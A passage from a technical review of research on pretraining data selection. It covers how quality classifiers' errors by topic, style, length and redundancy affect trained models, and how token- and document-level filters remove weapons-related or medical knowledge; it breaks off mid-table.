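For instance, suppose two uncorrelated features have errors that matter equally, and the kept examples have a variance of 4 along the first feature and 1 along the second. The value of an example is then x₁²/16 + x₂², so an example at (2, 0) has a value of 0.25 and one at (0, 2) has a value of 4. Both are equally far from the average, but the second is 16 times as valuable because the kept examples vary less along the second feature.

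### Selecting with an imperfect model

Kolossov and colleagues mainly study a developer who has many unlabeled examples and can label only some of them. The developer chooses which ones to label using a "surrogate", a model that already predicts the labels better than guessing, then obtains true labels for the chosen examples and trains a new model on them. The surrogate acts as the scorer, so we can use their theory to examine whether a more accurate scorer selects better data.

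The researchers analyze two extremes. In one, the amount of data grows without limit while the number of model parameters stays fixed. In the other, both grow together, but the features are normally distributed and the model is linear in them. In both cases the developer keeps a fixed fraction of the examples, choosing each one independently.

For an imperfect surrogate, the analysis assumes only that the true relation between features and labels lies in a neighborhood of the surrogate's predictions. The goal is to find the selection rule with the smallest worst-case error over that neighborhood. Under some technical conditions (a convex neighborhood, bounded labels, an error that varies continuously with the data, and freedom to choose examples jointly), the best rule is provably one that would be optimal for the worst relation in the neighborhood. A developer who just trusts the surrogate's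 predictions can do worse.

Their simplest example is estimating how often the label is positive in each of several categories of data. If the true rate in a category is θ and errors in all categories matter equally, the best number of examples from it is proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)), as long as the category has enough. Categories with rates closer to one half therefore need more examples. If the surrogate could be wrong by up to ε in either direction, and all plausible rates are below one half, the developer should replace the surrogate's estimate of θ with that estimate plus ε. For example, if the surrogate's rates are 5% and 40% and the developer trusts them, the second category should supply 2.2 times as many examples as the first. If each rate could be off by 5 percentage points, the ratio falls to 1.7.

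This shows that the best way to use a surrogate depends on how wrong it might be, so a better surrogate can lead to worse choices if the developer takes its predictions too literally. It doesn't prove that weaker surrogates select better data.

Kolossov and colleagues tested surrogates of different strengths on detecting whether another car was in view in photographs taken from a car. They selected each image with probability proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q was the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the image contained a car. An image with q = 0.5 was about 3.6 times as likely to be selected as one with q = 0.02. They trained the weak surrogate on about 1,500 images and the strong one on about 14,700, all separate from the images available for selection.

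With 34,345 images to select from, the choice of surrogate made no difference. With only 3,434, the weak surrogate selected better data than the medium and strong ones. This is consistent with the idea that trusting a surrogate's predictions can be a mistake, but the researchers did not test whether that was the cause. In simulations with artificial data, by contrast, results gradually worsened as the surrogate got worse.

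They also prove that training on selected examples can beat training on all of them, even when every label is true. The proof applies when all selected examples are weighted equally and including some examples increases the expected error. Dropping a small enough fraction then helps. They construct such cases for linear and logistic regression, using models whose form doesn't match the data. In the fixed-parameter setting, if the model is a correctly specified generalized linear model (a family that includes both kinds of regression), dropping examples can't improve on the full dataset.

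### When keeping less data helps

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) studies data whose labels may be wrong. Its model has three linear rules that sort examples into two classes. The true rule determines the correct class, a "generator" supplies the training labels, and an "oracle" determines which examples to keep. The developer trains a linear classifier on the kept examples.

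The features are normally distributed and, in the main results, independent with equal variance. The numbers of examples and features both grow without limit, at a fixed ratio. Each rule labels an example by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. If the weighted sums of two rules have correlation ρ, the rules disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of examples. A generator whose weighted sum has a correlation of 0.8 with the true rule's therefore mislabels about 20% of examples.

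Dohmatob and colleagues derive the exact error of the trained classifier for any oracle of this kind. This error depends on the oracle's correlation with the truth, which measures its accuracy, and on its correlation with the generator. Two equally accurate oracles can therefore produce different classifiers, much as two equally accurate scorers can in the simpler model above.

They then ask which examples the oracle should keep. "Hard" examples are those near the oracle's boundary between the two classes, and "easy" ones are far from it. The researchers assume that the oracle and the generator are positively correlated, that the share kept is fixed, and that data are abundant relative to the number of features, with no penalty on large weights. They consider rules that treat the two sides of the boundary alike and don't look at the training labels. Among these rules, they prove two results:

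- As both the generator and the oracle approach perfection, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error.
- If the generator is imperfect but the oracle approaches perfection, keeping the easiest examples does.

Both results assume a nearly perfect oracle, so neither can be used to rank oracles by accuracy. They also fix the share of examples kept, so they don't show whether to discard any at all. To find out, the researchers used their error formula and simulations to compare four situations, with a good or poor generator and with little or much data. Keeping only a small share of hard examples gave the lowest error when the generator was good and data were abundant. In the other three situations, keeping every example was best.

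The settings listed for these simulations are inconsistent. A perfect generator is the same rule as the truth, so the oracle must have the same correlation with both, but the paper lists a correlation of 1 with the truth and 0.5 with the generator. This may be a misprint. In a separate check of 15 other settings, the theory matched simulated errors to within 5%.

An experiment on ImageNet photographs gave results consistent with the two theorems. After training, a model labeled more images and chose which to keep for training a new model. Keeping the easy images worked better when the first model had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. But the same model acted as generator and oracle, so its labels improved along with its selection, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of a more accurate oracle.

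## Which scoring errors change the trained model

According to the selection formula, random scoring errors only shrink the gain from filtering, while errors that recur for one kind of document can do more damage or even help. To learn which errors matter in practice, researchers have examined what scorers select and, in most cases, trained models on the selected documents.

### Why a filter favors unusual text

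Developers often assume that a classifier trained to tell a small trusted set, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages will pick the pages most like the trusted set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by researchers at Apple and Oxford, explains why this isn't quite right. If a perfect classifier learns from equal numbers of trusted documents and web pages, its score for a given kind of document is

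score = t / (t + w)

where t is the share of the trusted set that consists of such documents and w is their share of the web. Suppose that recipes make up 10% of the trusted set and 10% of the web, while explanations of physics make up 2% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the web. Recipes then score 0.5 and physics explanations 0.95. A strict cutoff keeps the physics and discards the recipes, even though recipes are five times as common in the trusted set. To score high, a document has to be unusual for the web, and since much of the web is poor text, the filter ends up favoring documents far from the bulk of it.

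The researchers tested the consequences on RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They trained classifiers with five trusted sets, including OpenOrca (instructions with answers from language models), KnowledgePile (text on specialist subjects) and the questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark itself. For each classifier, they kept various shares of the web text and trained 350-million-parameter models on 8 billion tokens, without repeating any text.

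Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, although the strictest filters lowered it when the trusted set was mathematical text. But as the filter became stricter, the models' loss on the trusted set usually fell and then rose again. When the trusted set was OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted it worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did. Accuracy and loss improved together only when ARC-Easy was the trusted set.

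The researchers ranked the documents in KnowledgePile by the classifier's score and split them into tenths. As filtering got stricter, the trained model predicted the top tenth steadily better and the bottom tenth much worse. The top tenth was the most similar to ARC-Easy, which explains how benchmark accuracy could rise while average loss on the whole set got worse. Sampling web text to match the trusted set's mix of content imitates that set more faithfully than the classifier does, and it gave lower loss on OpenOrca but lower benchmark accuracy. So the classifier's selections differ systematically from the text it is supposed to imitate, and the difference improves accuracy on these benchmarks.

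The paper's other main result is that filtered web text can beat the trusted set as training data. To get a trusted set large enough to train on, the researchers took the 20% of web text that an OpenOrca classifier scored highest. They then trained a new classifier to recognize this text and kept the 1% of web text that it scored highest. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. Because the trusted set in this experiment was itself loosely filtered web text, the result shows that refiltering can improve on a loose filter, but not that filtered web pages would beat a large collection of carefully edited documents.

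### Letting in junk and losing good pages

The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding a small set of excellent pages. If so, a scorer that lets junk through should harm the trained model more than one that rejects good pages.

When the pool is large, accepting bad pages should harm the trained model more than missing good ones. Suppose a pool has 100 good pages and 900 bad ones, and the training run needs 50. A cautious scorer accepts a random 50 of the good pages and no bad ones. A lenient scorer accepts all 100 good pages and 100 bad ones. Both have an F1 of 0.67, but the cautious scorer fills the run with good pages, while half of the pages the lenient scorer supplies are bad. Missing a good page does almost no harm when another good page can take its place. If the run needed 200 pages, the developer would have to use each of the cautious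 scorer's pages four times, and the lenient scorer might be the better choice.

The experimental evidence is less clear. The same researchers made artificial junk by shuffling the tokens in some documents, then trained models on mixtures with different shares of shuffled text. Models trained on a cleaner mixture generally predicted even a dirtier mixture better than models trained on the dirtier one, so gibberish in the training data does harm. But models trained on the top-scoring 1% of the web also beat models trained on the top 20%, which already excluded the lowest-scoring four fifths, so removing the worst pages can't be the only benefit of filtering.

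Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, come close to testing both errors at once. Their team at Nvidia started with 1.8 trillion tokens of web text, from which a standard set of hand-written rules and a perplexity filter would remove about 420 billion. Some 23 billion of the removed tokens came from pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 3 or higher. The team trained one model with 8 billion parameters on each of three versions of the data:

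| Pages subject to the rules | MMLU (%) | Average of eight other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Only those with low FineWeb-Edu scores | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| None | 55.5 | 60.3 |

Keeping the high-scoring pages raised MMLU by 3.4 points. Bringing back the low-scoring pages as well then lowered it by 2.0 points. These results suggest that discarding good pages and keeping bad ones both harm the model, and that discarding good pages does more harm. However, the eight other benchmarks fell slightly at both steps. The change in MMLU is also surprisingly large given that 23 billion tokens is less than 2% of the text, so chance may account for part of it. In addition, the "good" pages were good only by the standard of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which suits MMLU particularly well.

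### Mistakes near the cutoff and far from it

In another experiment, Su and colleagues measured how much the position of a scoring mistake in the ranking matters. They sorted web pages into 20 quality buckets, numbered 0 to 19. For each bucket, they took a model already trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with 34% of the new text coming from that bucket. This showed how useful each bucket's pages were at that stage of training.

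The top bucket, 19, gave much better benchmark scores than any other, while buckets 12 to 18 were almost equal. A scorer could therefore swap pages between buckets 13 and 17 with little effect on the model, but confusing bucket 18 with bucket 19 would harm it. The swap between 13 and 17 lowers a rank correlation far more, because the pages move further. A developer who keeps only the very best pages needs a scorer that is accurate at the top of the ranking, but if the cutoff is around bucket 15, many mistakes on either side of it would do little harm.

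The clearest difference in the bucket results was between excellent pages and good ones, which also suggests that filtering doesn't help mainly by removing junk. However, the two studies used different scorers, model sizes and benchmarks, and a model that has already seen 900 billion tokens may gain more from unusual, information-rich pages than a small model at the start of training.

Developers can also train a scorer on difficult cases. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* replaced the usual random negative examples with pages that a preliminary classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages were typically fluent but not very useful, such as repetitive instructions. The new classifiers selected better training data in French and Spanish, which suggests that mistaking fluent text for useful text does some harm.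 However, changing the negative examples also changes what the classifier learns to look for, so the gain may not come from accuracy alone.

### Errors by topic and format

Text filtered for educational value will probably contain a higher proportion of science and a lower proportion of fashion than the web as a whole. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from such changes in the mix of content. They sorted web pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to select 29 billion tokens from a pool of 200 billion, and did the same with the DCLM classifier. For each selection, they then built a comparison set with the same mix of topics and formats, but with pages chosen at random within each category.

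They trained models with a billion parameters on all of these datasets and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks:

| Training data | Imitating FineWeb-Edu (%) | Imitating DCLM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Filter's topics, random pages | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Filter's formats, random pages | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Filter's topics and formats, random pages | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Pages the filter chose | 54.2 | 55.1 |

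The mix of topics and formats alone recovered 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's gain but only 35% of the DCLM classifier's. These percentages are imprecise, because a chance half-point change in one model's score would move the 84% by about 19 percentage points. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the FineWeb-Edu classifier works mostly by choosing the right kinds of page, while the DCLM classifier does more to select good pages within each kind.

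Wettig and colleagues also tried to correct the mix of categories. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would best suit MMLU and HellaSwag, and then used each filter to choose the best pages within every category. Correcting the mix raised the average score across nine benchmarks from 54.2% to 56.2% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and from 55.1% to 56.1% with the DCLM classifier. Because they had tuned the mixture for two of those benchmarks, the other seven are a fairer test. The average gains on those seven were 1.6 points with FineWeb-Edu and 0.7 points with DCLM. A model trained on random pages in the corrected mix averaged 54.6% across all nine, so using either filter to choose pages within categories added about 1.5 points.

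The largest improvement from correcting the mix was on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense. The model trained on the FineWeb-Edu classifier's selection scored 56.0%, below the 57.5% for the unfiltered pool, and correcting the mix raised the score to 62.5%. The classifier had been discarding too many pages of the kinds that help with this test, such as tutorials and pages about homes and hobbies.

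An overall accuracy figure can hide this kind of error. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of pages about science and cooking, and half the pages on each subject are good. A scorer ranks the pages perfectly within each subject but places every science page above every cooking page. Of all the pairs of a good page and a bad page, it misorders only those that pair a good cooking page with a bad science page. These are a quarter of the total, so its ROC-AUC is 0.75. If the developer keeps the top 25%, every page kept is good and precision is perfect, but the model is trained on no cooking pages. A scorer that makes scattered random mistakes could have the same ROC-AUC and keep good pages on both subjects. Measuring recall separately for each subject would reveal the difference, because the biased scorer's recall is 100% for science and 0% for cooking.

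### How little two good filters agree

Su and colleagues compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated as high quality in one Common Crawl snapshot. Together the classifiers selected 11.4 million pages, but both selected only 10.1% of them. These shared pages made up 22% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's selections and 16% of the DCLM classifier's. Dictionaries and encyclopedias were prominent among the websites the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, while the DCLM classifier selected more from blogs, question-and-answer sites and fan fiction.

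Each classifier would look very inaccurate if a developer used the other's choices as reference labels, yet models trained on the two selections performed about equally well. Many of the pages that each classifier rejects must therefore be useful, and a developer who needs more text might recover them by combining scorers.

Su and colleagues combined the DCLM classifier with two new classifiers of educational value, trained to reproduce ratings from Mixtral and from Nvidia's Nemotron-340B. They scored each page by the highest of its three percentile ranks, so a high rank from one classifier was enough for a page to qualify. For each selection of pages, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from web text. The last column below leaves out Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations.

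| Scorer | Share of tokens kept | Average of nine benchmarks (%) | Without Social IQa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| Educational value, Mixtral's ratings | 9% | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Educational value, Nemotron's ratings | 14% | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| DCLM and both new classifiers combined | 25% | 59.4 | 61.1 |

The combination has the best average, but its lead depends on a single benchmark. On Social IQa, where each question has three possible answers, models trained on the DCLM and Nemotron selections scored about 34%, close to guessing, while the other models scored about 46%. Without that benchmark, the DCLM classifier has the best average. The stronger finding is that the combination kept two to three times as much text as any single scorer except Nemotron's, with no clear loss of quality. Less repetition may also have helped the combination.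 Based on the paper's token counts, training would have gone through the FineWeb-Edu selection about five times and the combined selection less than twice.

Ali and colleagues combined scorers in the opposite way, keeping only pages that passed all three of their cutoffs, and also reported an improvement. Requiring agreement should remove junk that one scorer mistakenly rates highly, while keeping any page that passes at least one cutoff recovers good pages that the other scorers miss. The better choice probably depends on how much text the developer needs.

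### Errors of style

A classifier may also respond to a page's style instead of its content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, researchers had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two educational classifiers from *Nemotron-CC*.

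The rewritten pages scored higher on average with all three classifiers. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by about 0.4. According to the paper's abstract, about 7% of pages went from below the FineWeb-Edu classifier's cutoff to above it, but the figures in the detailed results are 6% for this classifier and just over 7% for the one based on Mixtral. Even at 6%, rewriting would nearly double the number of pages accepted, because the FineWeb-Edu classifier normally accepts about 7.5%, by the counts in its model card. Anyone who wanted to get poor or misleading text into training data could exploit this.

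The effect appeared in all 26 subject areas examined, and the researchers attribute much of it to the labels. Three students rated the same 100 pages, chosen because their two versions' scores differed especially widely. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of the model whose ratings trained the FineWeb-Edu classifier. A constant difference would not change how the classifier ranks pages, and the 100 pages were extreme cases. But if the rater is influenced by style, a classifier that copies its ratings perfectly will be too, and the problem will not show up in its held-out accuracy.

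The researchers trained no language models, so they did not show that this preference makes the selected data worse. The preference might even be partly justified. When Su and colleagues had a language model rewrite their lowest-quality pages in Wikipedia's style, the trained model's average benchmark score rose from 52.5% to 54.0%. MMLU fell by about a point, which they suggest may be because the rewriting introduced false information. The rewriting also removed errors and redundant text, so the gain doesn't show that the style itself helps. To test the effect of style, a researcher could train one model on pages that pass a filter because of their style and another on equally informative pages that fail it.

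Document length can also bias a classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than typical web pages, gave higher scores to short pages. Adjusting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples didn't remove the bias. It disappeared only when the web pages used as negative examples were about as short as the positive ones.

However, formatting features may sometimes be good enough for selecting training data. In the cross-lingual study, a classifier trained only on Nordic languages was used to select French web pages. Models trained on those pages had a higher average benchmark score than models trained on pages selected by a classifier trained on French. It is unclear whether the Nordic classifier had learned something general about informative writing or had picked up formatting that good sources share across languages.

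### Errors that appear only in the whole selection

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) suggest in *DsDm* that selecting text that resembles good sources can fail because the selected pages are too similar to each other. They used two methods to search C4, a collection of web text already cleaned with rules, for text similar to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. One was a classifier like GPT-3's. The other, DSIR, matches how often short word sequences occur in the good sources.

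Neither the classifier nor DSIR beat random selection at any of the four model sizes tested. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score over 15 benchmarks was 36.3% with random text, 35.6% with the classifier and 35.2% with DSIR. These differences are small, and much of the classifier's deficit comes from a test of matching brackets. But Li and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on similar sources did worse than no classifier. Both teams started with text from which rule-based cleaning had already removed the worst material, so a preference for formal writing may have had little left to improve.

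Engstrom and colleagues did much better by estimating usefulness directly. They used small models to estimate how much each piece of text would raise or lower the loss on three target tasks, then selected the pieces estimated to lower it most. The model trained on this selection averaged 38.3%, the same as a larger model trained on random text with twice the compute. Some of the selected text looked poor, including a clumsy advertisement for sofas and a dictionary entry followed by nearly identical nonsense sentences. Some of the lowest-ranked text contained questions and answers, which a person might have expected to help.

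The method adds up each selected text's separate effect, so it doesn't account for how similar the texts are to one another. Its success therefore shows that similarity to good sources is a poor predictor of usefulness, but it doesn't show that the other methods failed because their selections lacked variety.

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, test the effect of combinations more directly, although only for text written by language models. They measured each text's individual value by training a model with and without it and comparing the loss on a reference set. They then built groups of 5,120 texts that had almost the same average individual value but differed in variety. Some groups came from a single cluster of related texts and others from as many as 20 clusters. The values of whole groups, measured in the same way, varied much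 more than the individual averages.

They also derive a limit on how far the two measures can differ:

|average individual value − group value| ≤ (βη²/2) × σ²

Here β is a bound on how sharply the reference loss curves, η is the size of a training step, and σ² measures how differently the texts in the group would change the model's weights. Doubling σ quadruples the possible error, so individual scores are least reliable for groups whose texts would change the weights in different ways. In the experiments, σ² had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual gap.

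A model with 400 million parameters averaged 32.0% on eight benchmarks when its training data was chosen by group value, 31.2% when it was chosen by individual value, and 30.9% when it was chosen at random. Almost all of the lead over individual selection came from SQuAD, where group selection scored 16.2% and individual selection scored 10.3%. With groups twice as large, group selection was only 0.2 points ahead of random selection.

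Jiao and Xiong also compared several practical methods for selecting from pools of rephrased web pages. The FineWeb-Edu classifier and two other methods that score each text separately did worse on tests that require written answers than two methods that consider how texts relate. All the methods performed similarly on multiple-choice tests. Redundancy may matter less in an ordinary pool, because web text is more varied than machine-written text, but one result hints that it matters there too. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, models trained on web pages with average scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5%, possibly because the average pages were more varied.

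### Which errors an accuracy test would reveal

ROC-AUC and F1 are calculated from each document's score and label, so they don't measure redundancy between documents or reveal a bias that the labels share. Topic errors do affect both metrics, but a single overall figure doesn't distinguish them from random errors. The evidence on random errors in quality scorers is still mainly mathematical, although researchers have deliberately flipped labels in filters for harmful text.

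| Type of error | Evidence that it changes the trained model | Would ROC-AUC or F1 reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The selection formula predicts a smaller gain; untested in isolation for quality scorers | Yes, both fall |
| Near the cutoff | Depends on the cutoff: a large gap between the top two of 20 quality buckets, almost none among buckets 12 to 18 | F1 at that cutoff does; ROC-AUC mixes these errors with all others |
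| Far from the cutoff | Shuffled text harms models; whether junk let in costs more than good pages lost is unresolved | Partly: ROC-AUC penalizes large misplacements more, while F1 counts all mistakes alike |
| By topic or format | Correcting the mix raised average benchmark scores by 1 to 2 points | Only if the developer calculates results for each topic and format |
| By style | Rewriting changes 6% to 7% of decisions; effect on the trained model untested | Only if the labels do not share the bias |
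| Redundancy | Some evidence for machine-written text; untested in isolation for web text | No |

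## Filters for dangerous knowledge: what happens when the classifier is wrong

Some developers also use document scorers to keep a language model from learning things that could help someone cause mass harm, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. The scorer flags documents that seem to cover the dangerous subject, and the developer removes them. Recall here is the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches. A good filter keeps the model from learning the dangerous subject without making it less capable at anything else.

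Another good page can usually replace one that a quality filter wrongly discards, but if a filter for dangerous knowledge misses a dangerous document, the model trains on it.

### Why accuracy misleads when the target is rare

Suppose a pool has a billion documents, of which one million (0.1%) are dangerous. The table compares a scorer that flags nothing with two others, one of which flags documents more readily than the other. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless documents that a scorer flags.

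| Scorer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Cautious | 95% | 1% | 99.0% | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Aggressive | 99% | 5% | 95.0% | 10,000 | 50 million |

The most accurate scorer is useless, while the aggressive scorer lets through the fewest dangerous documents despite being the least accurate. The aggressive scorer also has a lower F1 than the cautious one (0.04 against 0.16), because only 2% of the documents it flags are dangerous. Yet it discards only 5% of the pool. Losing that 5% will hardly affect the model if it is a mixture of everything on the web, but if it includes most of the pool's biology, the model will be much worse at biology.

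### Flipping labels on purpose

The most direct evidence on classifier errors comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead while keeping related subjects such as biology.

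Rathi and Radford's main classifier labels individual tokens, so the filter can remove a medical phrase from a page about something else. Flagged tokens either stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them, or are replaced with a placeholder. Rathi and Radford calculated how much less compute a model trained on unfiltered text needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the placeholder method made learning medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for removing whole documents.

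The token labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people or models can describe. Rathi and Radford found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a small classifier to copy the labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.894 on held-out web text.

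To find out how much errors matter, they flipped each of this classifier's labels with probability r, in both directions, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. If the classifier's accuracy is a, a label ends up correct when the classifier was right and the label stayed the same, or when the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it. This gives

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

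Rathi and Radford use an accuracy of a = 0.89, so flipping a fraction r of the labels gives an error rate of 0.11 + 0.78r. The error rate is 11% with no flips and 18.8% with one label in ten flipped. With half the labels flipped, it is 50% and the labels carry no information.

A small increase in the best classifier's error rate made the filter much less effective, but once the error rate was high, further errors made little difference. The initial drop is steep partly because effectiveness is measured in compute, and a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in compute.

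Another plausible reason is that the same fact appears in many places. If a fact appears in 20 passages and the filter misses each with 1% probability, the chance that at least one gets through is 18%. With a 5% miss rate, the chance is 64%. Once most facts have got through at least once, further misses add less.

The starting error of 11% counts disagreements with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes of their own, so the classifier may sometimes have been right when it disagreed. And because the flips went both ways, the experiment doesn't separate the harm of missing medical tokens from the harm of removing ordinary ones.

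### Trading precision for recall

Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer lowers its cutoff until it catches nearly all the harmful text. The filter also discards a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn what it needs from the text that remains.

The amount of harmless text a filter discards depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose that the scores of dangerous and harmless documents follow bell curves of equal width. A scorer with an ROC-AUC of 0.98 then has to discard 28% of the harmless documents to catch 99% of the dangerous ones, and a scorer with an ROC-AUC of 0.92 has to discard 63%. The weaker scorer would still keep about 370 million out of a billion harmless documents. A developer with more text than it needs might accept this loss, although the filter would probably remove nearly everything on closely related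 subjects.

To test the idea, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens that their filter removed. In large enough models, removing more gave a better combination of high medical loss and low non-medical loss. At any given model size, though, removing more also made the model worse at non-medical text. They used their best classifier, so the experiment shows that removing more tokens can help, but not that it makes up for a weak classifier.

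### Six classifiers at the same removal rate

Rathi and Radford also compared six real classifiers they had built while developing their method, with F1 scores on held-out web text ranging from 0.812 to 0.894. The weakest used ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose network with 395 million parameters. The others used smaller networks trained for the purpose, some partly on medical papers. Rathi and Radford set each classifier's cutoff to remove 20% of tokens, then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on each version of the data. Classifiers with a higher ROC-AUC were generally better filters.

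This is close to the ideal test of whether accuracy matters, because the pool, the labels and the share removed were all the same. Reflection found a similar result when it compared two scorers trained on the same labels, but that was only one pair. The six classifiers were all simple probes, which predict a label from a network's internal activity, so they may have made similar mistakes. The test of the trained models also favored accurate classifiers, because Rathi and Radford used the autoencoder method to clean their medical test text. The classifier that best copied the autoencoder's labels therefore also best matched the test text.

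### Labels for tokens and labels for documents

Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 of 0.941, higher than the token classifier's 0.894, but it was a much worse filter. The two scores refer to different tasks. A document classifier can label every document correctly and still filter poorly, because medical text is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and only half the tokens in the documents that the classifier flagged were medical. A document filter would have to discard a great deal of other text to catch the scattered passages.

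Token classifiers were also more robust to poor training labels. Rathi and Radford trained some on coarse labels, giving every token the label of the document or sentence that contained it. These classifiers were only slightly less accurate than one trained on detailed labels. When language models were trained on the filtered text, the coarsely trained classifiers still proved effective as filters, though a little worse, and the gap grew with the size of the language model.

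In a second experiment, Rathi and Radford used a weak classifier, built on a network with 13 million parameters, to label half of the training set, then trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one when both classified tokens, but consistently less accurate when both classified documents. One possible reason is that errors could average out over the token classifier's millions of labeled examples, while the document classifier had at most tens of thousands. They measured only classification accuracy here and did not train language models on the filtered text.

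### When the classifier with the best F1 did not help

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six kinds of classifier:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content
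- two methods that flag a document if a model specialized in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
- a fastText classifier
- a list of names associated with such weapons

Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, to produce harmful documents. The ordinary version answered science questions from MMLU to produce harmless ones. The prompted Claude classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. They did not calculate an F1 for the list of names, because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

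Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so the fine-tuned model did the first scan in every filter. Chen and colleagues trained language models with three filters and compared what the models knew about weapons and about ordinary chemistry and biology:

| Filter | F1 of its classifiers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 0.94 | Reduced weapons knowledge; chosen as the final filter |
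| Fine-tuned model plus list of names | 0.94; none for the list | No consistent improvement over the fine-tuned model alone |
| Fine-tuned model, then prompted Claude | 0.94 and 0.96 | Slightly increased weapons knowledge |

The filter that included the classifier with the highest F1 gave the worst result. To explain this, Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the generated ones, and that examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than a prompt can. F1 failed to predict the outcome even though the harmful test documents were answers to WMDP questions and WMDP was also used to measure the trained models' knowledge of weapons. This overlap should have made F1 a better predictor.

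The comparison is still a weak test of F1. No model was trained on data filtered by the prompted classifier alone, and a gap of 0.02 on generated documents is small. If the second step only rechecked documents the first had flagged, it could return some to the training data but could not catch any the first had missed. The range of possible outcomes was also narrow, since the unfiltered model answered only 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. At the chosen cutoff, the best filter reduced the score to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's margin over guessing.

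### A blocklist with poor precision

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to weapons out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions, a stage called annealing.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on dangerous topics. Any document containing at least two of the terms goes to the second stage, a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier that decides whether to remove it. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the second stage and remove everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

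On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98%, a precision of 44% and an accuracy of 55%. Since 64% of the test documents were harmless, a scorer that flagged nothing would have been more accurate. O'Brien and colleagues report no precision or recall for the second stage.

The 98% recall applies mainly to scientific papers, including versions that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams. The test set also included ordinary web documents, but O'Brien and colleagues took these from documents that the blocklist had flagged. The blocklist therefore caught every dangerous document among them and raised a false alarm on every harmless one, so we don't know how many dangerous web documents it misses.

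The filters worked well anyway. The table shows the effect of using the same filter in both stages of training. The result for the lenient classifier comes from the *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model card, which the research group EleutherAI published with the models. The third column averages scores on two versions of the WMDP biology test, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter | Annealing documents removed | Weapons-related biology (%) | Four general benchmarks (%) |
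|---|---|---|---|
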